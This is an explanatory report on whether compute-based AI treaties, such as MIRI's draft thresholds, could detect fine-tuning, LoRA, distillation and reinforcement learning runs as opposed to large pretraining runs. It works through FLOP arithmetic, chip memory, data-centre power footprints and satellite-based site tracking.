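# Detecting fine-tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning runs compared with large pretraining runs

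## The workloads to be told apart, and the quantities that measure them

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to make an AI model. The leading models are trained in very large runs on thousands of specialised chips, so most proposals to limit AI development start by counting that arithmetic. A developer would need a permit for a run above some number of operations, or would be barred from doing it. This approach suits large runs because a building full of such chips needs a great deal of power and cooling and is hard to hide.

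A developer can also train an existing model further. These runs are usually much smaller than large pretraining runs, and some improve the model considerably. Whether anyone could detect one and tell it apart from ordinary work on the same chips depends on what the chips are doing in each case.

### The workloads

The models are neural networks, long chains of multiplications and additions whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training a model means changing its weights.

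Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage. The developer feeds the model a very large body of data, mostly text, and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of the next fragment of a word (a token). All later changes to the weights are called post-training, and each post-training run starts from a base model.

Fine-tuning, the simplest kind of post-training, continues the pretraining procedure on a smaller set of selected examples, such as good answers to medical questions. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. The developer freezes the original weights, adds a small set of new ones, and trains only those.

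In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student goes through ordinary training, while the teacher only generates responses to prompts.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer or a sequence of actions (a rollout), a program or another model grades it, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A reinforcement learning run therefore alternates between generating text and changing weights.

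Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's replies. It does not change the model's weights.

### One training step

A training run repeats a short cycle, often many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of examples through the network layer by layer and compare its predictions with the right answers. The size of the error is called the loss. In the backward pass, the chips go through the layers in reverse and calculate each weight's gradient, which is how much a small change in that weight would raise or lower the loss. To do this, they have to store intermediate results from the forward pass, which takes a lot of memory.

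When a run uses many chips, each group of chips has usually worked on a different slice of the batch, so the chips exchange and average their gradients in a burst of traffic across the links between them. The optimizer then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, generally using a running record of earlier gradients, and the next batch begins. In large runs this cycle takes about a second. Its regular alternation between computing and communicating is the iteration cadence.

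Of these steps, inference runs only the forward pass. It has no correct answer to compare its output with, so it computes no loss, runs no backward pass, exchanges no gradients and updates no weights. A large model may still be split across several chips that exchange data during inference, so traffic between chips is, on its own, weak evidence of training.

A detector can look for these missing parts. Training repeatedly rewrites the weights in memory, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists monitoring those changes as a possible test, with a development time of under three years. The same report rejects numerical precision as a test, although it sounds easier, because developers have trained large models in low-precision formats that people tend to associate with inference. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*,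 Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the electrical traces that chips leave while they work and found training particularly recognisable by its optimizer update.

Post-training is harder to distinguish from inference. LoRA keeps the forward pass and most of the backward pass but shrinks the gradient exchange and the update to a small fraction of their usual size, which leaves less for a detector to find. Reinforcement learning can consist of long stretches of inference with short updates between them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may become an unreliable basis for regulation as fine-tuning grows more powerful and developers use more computing at inference time. Many proposals depend on this distinction. An agreement that restricts training but not inference requires a way to tell them apart on monitored chips, and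 *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) starts from that requirement.

### Counting operations

A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP is the number of these operations, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second.

Chips differ in speed, so researchers convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, after a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. No run sustains that peak, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. The share of the peak that a run achieves is its utilisation. Then:

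operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

A thousand H100s that run for 30 days at 35 per cent utilisation perform about 9 × 10^23 operations.

An outsider can often learn three of the four factors: the number of chips from sales records or a visit, the peak speed from the manufacturer, and the time from the dates. Utilisation is harder to learn, but setting it to 100 per cent gives an upper limit on the operations the chips could have performed, which may be all a regulator needs. The formula counts training and inference operations alike, so it cannot show whether a cluster spent the month training a model or answering customers' questions.

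The European Commission (2025) includes a hardware-based approach of this kind in its guidelines for AI developers. The alternative, according to PPC Land's *eu clarifies ai model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, is to calculate the operations from the model's architecture. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight per token of training text, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. This calculation needs facts only the developer has, so an outsider can attempt only the hardware method.

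### A yardstick: MIRI's thresholds

How hard detection is depends on the rule being enforced. The most useful rule to measure against is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text of the proposed agreement, which the United States and China would lead. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them give figures for computing, and MIRI's limits are the lowest, so its proposal is the most demanding of the four for a detector.

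The draft agreement requires developers to declare any training run above 10^22 FLOP in advance, get approval for it and accept monitoring. It forbids post-training above 10^23 FLOP and all training above 10^24 FLOP. Models from before the agreement remain legal to use, and developers may continue to post-train them with up to 10^23 FLOP. Any further training of these models counts as post-training, even if the developer resumes pretraining.

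Owners must also register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and place it in a monitored facility. (A second test, based on the chips' memory, is meant to stop developers from spreading a run over many small sites.) Sixteen H100s are two ordinary eight-chip servers, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A well-funded university laboratory might own that many.

MIRI proposes thresholds on operations (FLOP) because a developer can estimate them before training and outsiders can check them against the chips. MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until after training, when it may be too late. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI staff concede that the operation count tracks ability only roughly, and that the effect of post-training operations is among the least understood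 parts of the relationship between the two.

The individual thresholds rest on judgement. MIRI set the ban at 10^24 operations, slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24. It judged that models of that size were not yet dangerous, but it wanted a margin because methods improve. It cites an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall about threefold a year. At that rate, the margin below DeepSeek-V3 would last about a year, and the draft dates from November 2025. MIRI calls the threshold a gamble and expects negotiators to revise it.

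The lower cap on post-training has a different purpose, which is to limit changes to models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations and had published the weights of many of them. No treaty can recall those weights, but MIRI thinks it is feasible to stop people from making large modifications to them.

The 10^22 threshold is high enough that hobbyists will not cross it by accident, and MIRI regards models trained at that scale as harmless so far. Monitoring runs above it would also show the authorities how fast methods were improving despite the treaty's research restrictions.

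The 16-chip limit is supposed to fit these lines. Sixteen H100s at full FP16 speed perform 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second, so the formula gives the time a cluster just under the limit would need:

| Operations | Rule in MIRI's draft | 16 H100s at FP16 peak | At 35% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Declaration, approval, monitoring | 7 days | 21 days |
| 10^23 | Ban on post-training | 73 days | 209 days |
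| 10^24 | Ban on all training | 730 days | about 5.7 years |

Assuming full speed is more realistic than it looks. Scher and colleagues assume 50 per cent utilisation in FP8, an 8-bit format in which an H100 runs twice as fast as in FP16, and this equals full speed in FP16. Their rule counts either the FP16 equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so switching to FP8 does not increase a developer's compute allowance. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic.

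MIRI defends the limit on the grounds that two years is an unprecedentedly long time for a training run and that somebody might notice. This is a fair point for pretraining, but it is much weaker for post-training, where the ban starts at a tenth of the operations and a cluster within the limit could reach it in ten weeks. About 110 chips at 35 per cent utilisation could reach it in 30 days. A cluster of that size would be illegal without registration, but someone would have to find it. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to locate, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites stop being reliable at around 10,000 H100-equivalents, and conclude that the search for hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail as the limits are lowered. MIRI writes that its own 16-chip limit "unfortunately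 probably isn't reliably monitorable".

### Who would do the monitoring

Three kinds of monitor could be looking at a given set of chips, and they have very different powers.

A cloud host rents its chips to customers. Because it owns the machines, it can read their power use and network traffic without asking anybody, and its contracts can require customers to identify themselves and state their purpose. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include checks on customers by compute providers. A host does not normally see a customer's code or data, and it sees only the part of the work that runs on its own machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a single actor may be behind jobs that seem to come from many unrelated customers.

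A national regulator can enforce the law within its borders, and the clearest working example is the European Union's AI Office. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the office within two weeks of passing the statutory threshold and keep records of how it estimated its compute, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Since August 2026 the office has also been able to demand information, evaluate models, require safety measures and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *commission releases ai act guidelines and meta wont sign code of practice*. These are strong powers over developers who have come forward, but to find those who have not, a state would need the tools that Scher and colleagues list: compulsory reporting of chip clusters,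 sales records, interviews with data-centre technicians and, where it suspects smuggling, the police.

A foreign inspector's powers depend on the treaty, and MIRI's draft grants extensive ones. Before a run above 10^22 FLOP can start, the developer must hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the operations, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. The treaty body can ask for copies of the model during training and can order a pause. At registered facilities it can install cameras and power meters, and rerun declared work to see whether the results match. If it cannot tell what the chips are doing after that, the owner must switch them off. Inspectors may not take data out of the building.

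No international agreement in force by late November 2026 appears to give anyone that role. The United States and China came closest, but none of their announced deals covers compute limits. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the mechanism for reporting serious incidents was still not operational in mid-November (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026; "SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI in general). When the two leaders met in Shenzhen that week, they agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In a speech there, Trump rejected any global regulation of AI (Interfax-Ukraine,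 *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*).

Other recent agreements and rules cover different subjects. The declaration that the United States and nine partners signed in November concerns supply chains and the theft or smuggling of AI technology. New American export restrictions cover chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, so they govern who may use the chips. The White House Accord of September 2026, between Trump and six technology companies, provides for outside auditors of the companies' safeguards but, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, for no common auditor appointed by government. The accord is also voluntary. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a commentary by a former official, finds nothing in it that legally compels the signatories to change their behaviour.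 The AI Act binds developers, but it is the law of one bloc, and the compute figures its regulator receives are the developers' own estimates.

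## The physical footprint of a frontier pretraining run

Limits on training compute rely on somebody being able to find a large pretraining run. The difficulty depends on how many operations the run performs, how many chips it uses, how much power they draw and how long the run lasts. DeepSeek and Meta have published most of these figures for one run each, and outside researchers have estimated them for a much larger run at xAI.

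### Three runs

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia made these chips for the Chinese market, with the H100's peak speed but slower links between chips. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days on that cluster.

As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which implies that the chips ran at about 35 per cent of their FP16 peak. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general scaling formulas to the same model and gets 2.9 × 10^24 operations and 2.5 million chip-hours, against the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported for the full training. This agreement makes the reported hours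 plausible, though some people have doubted DeepSeek's numbers. We cannot tell from it how many other chips the company owned or how many earlier attempts it made, and DeepSeek says its total excludes prior research and experiments.

Post-training DeepSeek-V3 took 5,000 chip-hours, which the cluster that pretrained it could finish in two and a half hours. At the pretraining run's utilisation, that is about 6 × 10^21 operations. MIRI's draft treaty would not require a developer to declare a run that small.

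Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, took more than ten times as many operations to pretrain as DeepSeek-V3. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports that pretraining took 3.8 × 10^25 operations on up to 16,384 H100s. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites a total of 30.84 million chip-hours.

The largest run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that it took about 5 × 10^26 operations and 246 million H100-hours. The H100-hours cover all of the model's training, not only pretraining. Both estimates rest largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch calls vague. Together they imply that the chips ran at 57 per cent of their peak FP16 speed, compared with about 41 per cent for Meta. Either xAI did much of the work in a faster 8-bit format or at least one of the estimates is off.

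Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4's training does not include the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus 1 site in Memphis had about 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025. If Grok 4 had used all of them throughout, its training would have taken 51 days.

Epoch AI finds that the number of operations used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. By its count, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10^26 operations, in February 2025, and the trend at the time of that analysis implied around 30 such models by the start of 2027. As of July 2026, Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Developers have probably passed it, but companies have released little about their closed models since early 2025. The available sites permit larger runs. A cluster of 300,000 H100-equivalents at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 9 × 10^26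 operations in 90 days.

### From operations to megawatts

Llama 3.1 405B is the best of the three runs for testing the arithmetic, because Meta published the inputs for nearly every step.

Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives:

6 × 405 billion weights × 15.6 trillion tokens = 3.8 × 10^25 operations

This matches Meta's own figure. Each H100 sustained about 400 trillion operations a second, so the 16,384 chips together performed 6.6 × 10^18 a second and needed 5.8 million seconds, or 67 days. Meta reports that the cluster spent just over 90 per cent of the elapsed time on useful training, so the run would have taken at most 75 days and 29 million chip-hours. The published total of 30.84 million is about 5 per cent higher, probably in part because the chips ran slightly slower in the later stages, when Meta trained on longer texts.

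Power can be estimated with the factors Epoch used for Grok 4. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Multiplying by 2.03 adds the rest of the server and the network equipment, and multiplying by 1.2 adds cooling and power conversion losses, for a total of about 1.7 kilowatts per chip at peak. Average draw during training is typically three quarters of peak, or 1.28 kilowatts.

For 16,384 chips this comes to 28 megawatts at peak and 21 on average, and 30.84 million chip-hours consume about 39 gigawatt-hours. Meta's engineers saw the site's draw jump by tens of megawatts when all the chips paused or restarted together, which fits a peak of 28. (The same factors turn Grok 4's 246 million hours into 315 gigawatt-hours, and Epoch rounds its own result to 310.)

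| Run | Operations | Chips | Duration | Average power | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2,048 H800s | 54 days | 2.6 MW | 3.4 GWh |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | up to 16,384 H100s | about 78 days | 21 MW | 39 GWh |
| Grok 4, all training | about 5 × 10^26 | 200,000 H100-equivalents (assumed) | 51 days | 260 MW | 310 GWh |

The Llama duration is the published chip-hours divided by the full 16,384 chips. The run would have taken longer if Meta used fewer chips for part of it.

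All three runs exceed the 10^24 operations at which MIRI's draft would ban training, but their physical footprints differ greatly. Training DeepSeek-V3 needed about as much power as a few thousand homes. Training Grok 4 would have needed a third of San Diego's average draw of 800 megawatts.

### Why the chips sit together

A developer who wanted to avoid attention might spread a run over many small buildings. The way chips cooperate makes this hard.

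Meta's model was too large for one chip, so Meta divided it among 128. Chips that held slices of the same layer had to exchange partial results many times in every training step, so Meta kept each group of them in a single eight-chip server, where the links are fastest. Meta ran 128 copies of the model at once, and the copies had to exchange gradients at the end of every step. The gradients for all 405 billion weights take up about 1.6 terabytes at 32 bits each, and no copy could start the next step until the exchange was complete.

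Chips spend much of their time waiting for data unless the links between them are very fast. DeepSeek found that, without special scheduling, its chips would have spent about as long communicating as computing. In its cluster, data moves at 160 gigabytes a second within a server and 50 between servers. Meta used 400-gigabit-per-second links between chips and housed the whole cluster in one building. Chips in the same group of 3,072 could all communicate at full speed, but traffic between groups had about a seventh of that capacity.

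Synchronous training is also fragile, because one failed chip can force the whole job to restart. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of the Llama run. Only 47 were planned, and most of the others came from faulty hardware.

Meta ran the gradient exchange over the longest and slowest links because that exchange tolerates delay better than the exchanges within a layer. This tolerance also lets a developer join a few large sites for one run, and Epoch AI expects developers who run short of chips in one place to consider spreading runs over several clusters.

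The remaining way to shrink the footprint is to use fewer chips for longer. Sixteen H100s, the limit in MIRI's draft, would need 19 years for DeepSeek-V3's pretraining and 220 years for Llama 3.1 405B. Long before that, the developer would do better to wait. Suppose a run needs T years on a given cluster with today's methods, and the operations needed for the same result fall threefold a year, the estimate that MIRI cites. A developer who waits t years before starting finishes after

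t + T / 3^t years

Waiting shortens the total time whenever T, the length of the run if started now, is more than 1/ln 3 years, or about 11 months. A developer facing a three-year run could leave the cluster idle for a year, complete the run in the following year, and finish a year sooner than by starting immediately. Epoch's model of the longest sensible run also includes better chips and growing budgets.

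This argument depends on methods continuing to improve, but MIRI's draft treaty would restrict the research that improves them, so a successful treaty would make slow runs more attractive. The argument also offers little reassurance about runs the size of DeepSeek-V3. A thousand H100s could have pretrained that model in 111 days, drawing at most 1.7 megawatts, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could find a cluster of that size.

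### What outsiders can see

A site with a hundred thousand chips takes months or years to build, and almost every stage leaves evidence that outsiders can collect. Epoch AI maintains the best-documented public database of such sites. The consultancy SemiAnalysis also analyses satellite images but sells its results to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

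In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers start from news reports, company announcements and databases. Free satellite images, which are frequent but coarse, show when a builder clears land and puts roofs on. Sharper commercial images show the equipment that distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse: rows of cooling units with large fans, lines of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Drones with thermal cameras can help establish whether a site is running.

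Public documents also give details of large data centres. In the United States, data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often lists the number of generators, their capacity and the owner. Grid operators sometimes announce large new customers, as MISO, the operator for much of the American Midwest, did in 2024.

To estimate power, Epoch mostly relies on cooling, because nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat that the site must remove. From the specifications of hundreds of products, Epoch worked out how a cooling unit's capacity depends on its type, its floor space and the number and size of its fans. It then counts the units:

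IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The overhead accounts for heat from sources such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and used the model to estimate 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched the equivalent of the water flow listed in a permit.

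When Epoch knows how many chips a site holds, it estimates the power by multiplying that number by the server power per chip and adding 14 per cent for other equipment. It trusts this method more, but for most sites it has to infer the chips from the power, the owner and the date.

Epoch reports that about 80 per cent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but some errors have been larger. It first estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin because its researchers had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard building can house tens of thousands of chips but has no cooling equipment that is obvious from above.

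As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, is second with 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824. Fairwater should become the largest, at 2,263 megawatts, when Microsoft completes it in 2028. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

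Epoch AI has also applied the method in China. Its *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on Huawei's site at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which has an estimated 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. *AI data centers updates* shows that Epoch revised the site's power from 184 to 170 megawatts on the same day, a change well within the usual margin of error.

Three gaps limit this evidence even as a way of finding sites.

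- **Small sites.** Epoch's threshold for including an American site is roughly 100 megawatts of planned IT power. A building made for the Llama run would have fallen short, and one made for DeepSeek-V3 would have needed about 3 per cent of it. By Epoch's estimate, the database covered 46 per cent of the world's working AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent.
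- **Private power.** The largest planned campuses, at several gigawatts, intend to build their own off-grid power plants, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plants reach extreme levels* (2026). They may never sign a large grid contract. A gas plant is hard to hide, though, and in the United States it needs an air-quality permit of its own. Epoch also finds that nearly all sites connect to the grid eventually.
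- **Chip sales.** China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes the difference as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $250,000 for an eight-chip server, $3 billion would buy about 96,000 chips, enough for more than 45 clusters of the size that trained DeepSeek-V3.

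### Capacity is not use

Even a perfect survey of the world's data centres would show only each site's capacity, not how it is used. Epoch's ranking measures the power a site can draw, which may be more than it uses. A large site often runs many jobs for several customers at once, and its rooftop fans look the same whether it is running training or inference.

A data centre's user can also change without any visible construction. xAI built Colossus 1 and trained Grok on it. In 2026 it agreed to rent the whole site, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That deal became public, but Epoch notes that arrangements between AI companies and data centre owners are often secret.

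A large stock of AI chips does not imply a large training run. Epoch estimates that the five frontier developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI labs within Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, to running openly published models, and to systems such as those that choose social media posts and ads.

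A site's capacity sets a maximum number of operations it can perform. At a small site, that maximum can rule out a run of Grok 4's size, but at a large one it is far too high to rule out smaller runs. A site like Colossus 1 at 35 per cent utilisation performs 10^24 operations, MIRI's limit for all training, in under three hours. One per cent of its chips could reach the post-training limit in 27 hours, with no change in satellite images or the site's grid contract.

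### Research and final runs

A developer's own research also makes detection harder. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that less than half of three companies' research computing went into the models they released. The rest went to running experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data, and training models that were never released.

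Denain and Wu estimated that final runs, including any post-training of the released models, took 9.6 per cent of research spending on computing at OpenAI, 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. For OpenAI they used an earlier Epoch estimate that about $500 million of the $5 billion it spent on research computing in 2024 went to final runs. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their research computing spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the operations used to train each model the two companies had released, then converted them to dollars using assumed ranges for chip utilisation and hourly chip prices.

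MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share falls to about 12 per cent, though that is a lower bound because the total still includes Hailuo's research costs. The figures are also shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations, because experiments use chips less efficiently.

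Even so, all three companies spent most of their research computing budget on work other than final runs. An inspector at a research cluster should therefore expect to find many training jobs of different sizes, most of which will never produce a released model. A forbidden post-training run would be one more such job. Denain and Wu also point out that a competitor who learns from the leaders which ideas work can skip much of the experimentation and reach similar results for a fraction of the cost. That competitor would need fewer chips in total, so outsiders would have less to find.

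## Fine-tuning and distillation runs and their footprint

Fine-tuning uses the same training step as pretraining, but on far less text. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its training data and methods, pretrained the 7-billion-weight version of its Olmo 3 model on 5.93 trillion tokens and used 45 billion, less than 1 per cent as many, for post-training. The share was about 0.5 per cent for a second small model in the same comparison. The number of chips does not fall in the same proportion, because the whole model has to fit in memory even when it processes little text.

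### Memory, chips and traffic

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the base model, so the chips' memory has to hold a gradient for each weight as well as the weights themselves and the intermediate results of the forward pass. It also has to hold the optimizer's records, which for each weight are usually two running averages of past gradients and a high-precision copy of the weight. *LoRAFusion* (2025) puts the total at 16 bytes per weight, not counting intermediate results, compared with 2 bytes for the weight alone.

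Full fine-tuning of a base model with 70 billion weights needs 1.12 terabytes of memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the run needs at least 14 of them, which in practice means two eight-chip servers. Two chips can hold the same model for inference. According to *LoRA Without Regret* by Thinking Machines Lab, which sells fine-tuning as a service, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as inference.

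LoRA removes most of this overhead. It replaces each weight matrix W with W + BA and trains only A and B, which are long, thin matrices whose shorter dimension is called the rank. According to *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024), one layer of Meta's Llama 2 7B has 45,088,768 weights, while the matrices added at rank 4 have only 60,416. Training stores gradients and optimizer records only for the added weights, so the total memory for weights, gradients and optimizer records falls nearly eightfold.

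Raschka, who writes tutorials on language models, points out that with LoRA the chips still have to hold the frozen base model, and the backward pass still has to go through it to reach the added weights in earlier layers. The chips must therefore keep the intermediate results, which take more memory as the batch grows. With one example at a time, fully fine-tuning Llama 2 7B took about 60 gigabytes, while LoRA took 23, which fits on a single gaming card. Sixty gigabytes is well under 16 bytes per weight, so developers can reduce the memory used by full fine-tuning too. With larger batches on eight data-centre chips, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that LoRA saved only about 15 per cent of peak memory and processed about 15 per cent fewer tokens per second.

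MIRI's draft treaty limits unregistered clusters by memory as well as by speed. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for full fine-tuning of a model with up to 80 billion weights, at 16 bytes per weight. At 2 bytes per weight, LoRA could fine-tune a model several times larger.

LoRA also reduces the traffic between chips. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion weights, so its gradients take up 32 gigabytes at 32 bits each. Thinking Machines Lab counts 3 million added weights for this model at rank 1 and 700 million at rank 256, so the LoRA gradients take up 12 megabytes and 2.8 gigabytes. Chips that split the model between them still have to exchange partial results, but for a small model that traffic stays inside one server.

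Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on datasets of the size usual in post-training, so developers can often use it without losing quality. LoRA did worse when the dataset held more information than the added weights could store, and sometimes when batches were large. A developer with hundreds of thousands of long examples would therefore have reason to choose full fine-tuning, which is easier to detect.

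### How many operations

The rule of six operations per weight per token applies to full fine-tuning as it does to pretraining. Thinking Machines Lab's derivation shows where the six comes from. For each weight, the forward pass performs one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass performs two such pairs, one to carry the error back to the previous layer and one to compute the weight's own gradient. Three pairs make six operations:

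operations = 6 × weights × training tokens

For a model with 70 billion weights and 50 million tokens, which is a substantial set of examples for a narrow purpose:

6 × 70 × 10^9 × 50 × 10^6 = 2.1 × 10^19 operations

Sixteen H100s at 30 per cent utilisation perform 4.7 × 10^15 operations a second and would finish the job in about 74 minutes. At $2 per H100-hour, the price used in the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), it would cost about $40.

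The same formula gives the number of tokens that fit under a limit. Only one of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, MIRI's, sets a figure for banned post-training, at 10^23 operations. For this model:

10^23 ÷ (6 × 70 × 10^9) ≈ 240 billion tokens

That is more than five times as much text as the Allen Institute used to post-train Olmo 3. The run would take 94,000 H100-hours and cost about $190,000. With fewer than 24 billion tokens, the run would not reach the 10^22 operations at which MIRI's draft requires a declaration.

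The token count includes every pass over the data. In an example from the European Commission's guidelines, a developer trained a model on 61 billion tokens 164 times, which the Commission counts as 10 trillion tokens. The count also includes the prompts in the training examples, which the model processes even though the developer does not train it to predict them. The formula leaves out some of the computation for comparing each token with the ones before it, which can become significant when the texts are very long.

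**LoRA.** The backward pass skips the gradients of the frozen weights, which removes one of the three pairs of operations. That leaves four operations per frozen weight plus six per added weight. The 74-minute job would take about 50 minutes at the same utilisation, and roughly 360 billion tokens would fit under MIRI's cap. The real saving may be smaller. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) reports training a very small model to the same standard both ways. LoRA needed more steps, so it took 0.95 times the operations of full fine-tuning at rank 8 and 0.85 times at rank 64. The researchers ran each version only once, so the ratios are approximate.

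**Mixture-of-experts models.** These models send each token through only some of their weights, so the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights per token, so fine-tuning it on 50 million tokens takes 1.1 × 10^19 operations, about half as many as the 70-billion-weight model needs. But the chips have to hold all 671 billion weights, which takes about 135 H100s at 16 bytes per weight. Fine-tuning such a model is therefore more likely to exceed a limit on chips than a limit on operations.

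Small mixture-of-experts models stay under both limits more easily. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B has 21 billion weights, of which 3.6 billion are active, according to Digital Applied (2026). One eight-chip server can hold everything needed for full fine-tuning, and a developer could train the model on 4.6 trillion tokens before reaching 10^23 operations. The Allen Institute pretrained its 7-billion-weight model on not many more tokens than that.

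### Kinds of distillation

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and selects one. Distillation can use the teacher model's probabilities, its selected tokens, or its evaluation of the student model's tokens.

In logit distillation, the developer trains the student to reproduce the probability the teacher assigns to every possible token at each position. This gives the student a lot of information per token, but the developer usually needs the teacher's weights to get all of these probabilities.

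A simpler method is to collect the teacher's answers, often including the reasoning it wrote first, and fine-tune the student on them. This needs only text. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, it has the same objective as matching the probabilities, because the sampled text reflects them on average. But the student trains only on text the teacher would write, so it doesn't learn to recover from mistakes the teacher never makes.

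On-policy distillation avoids this problem by letting the student write. The teacher reads the student's text and reports how probable it would have found each token. The training then reduces this quantity, called the reverse KL divergence:

average over the student's tokens of (log student's probability − log teacher's probability)

The loss in on-policy distillation is zero when the student and teacher models behave identically. A token that the student rated likely and the teacher rated unlikely adds a lot to the loss, so the training signal shows which step went wrong, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would only grade the final answer. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists three recent model families whose developers use the method: Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5. Qwen's developers reported that it took 1,800 GPU-hours, a tenth of what they used for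 reinforcement learning, and produced a better score on a mathematics test.

### Two computations, two owners

The teacher runs only forward passes, at two operations per weight per token. The student trains, at six. For distillation from collected answers, the cost is therefore roughly:

teacher: 2 × teacher's weights × tokens

student: 6 × student's weights × tokens

The teacher and student use the same amount of compute when the teacher is three times the student's size. In on-policy distillation, the student also generates the text, which raises its compute to eight operations per weight per token.

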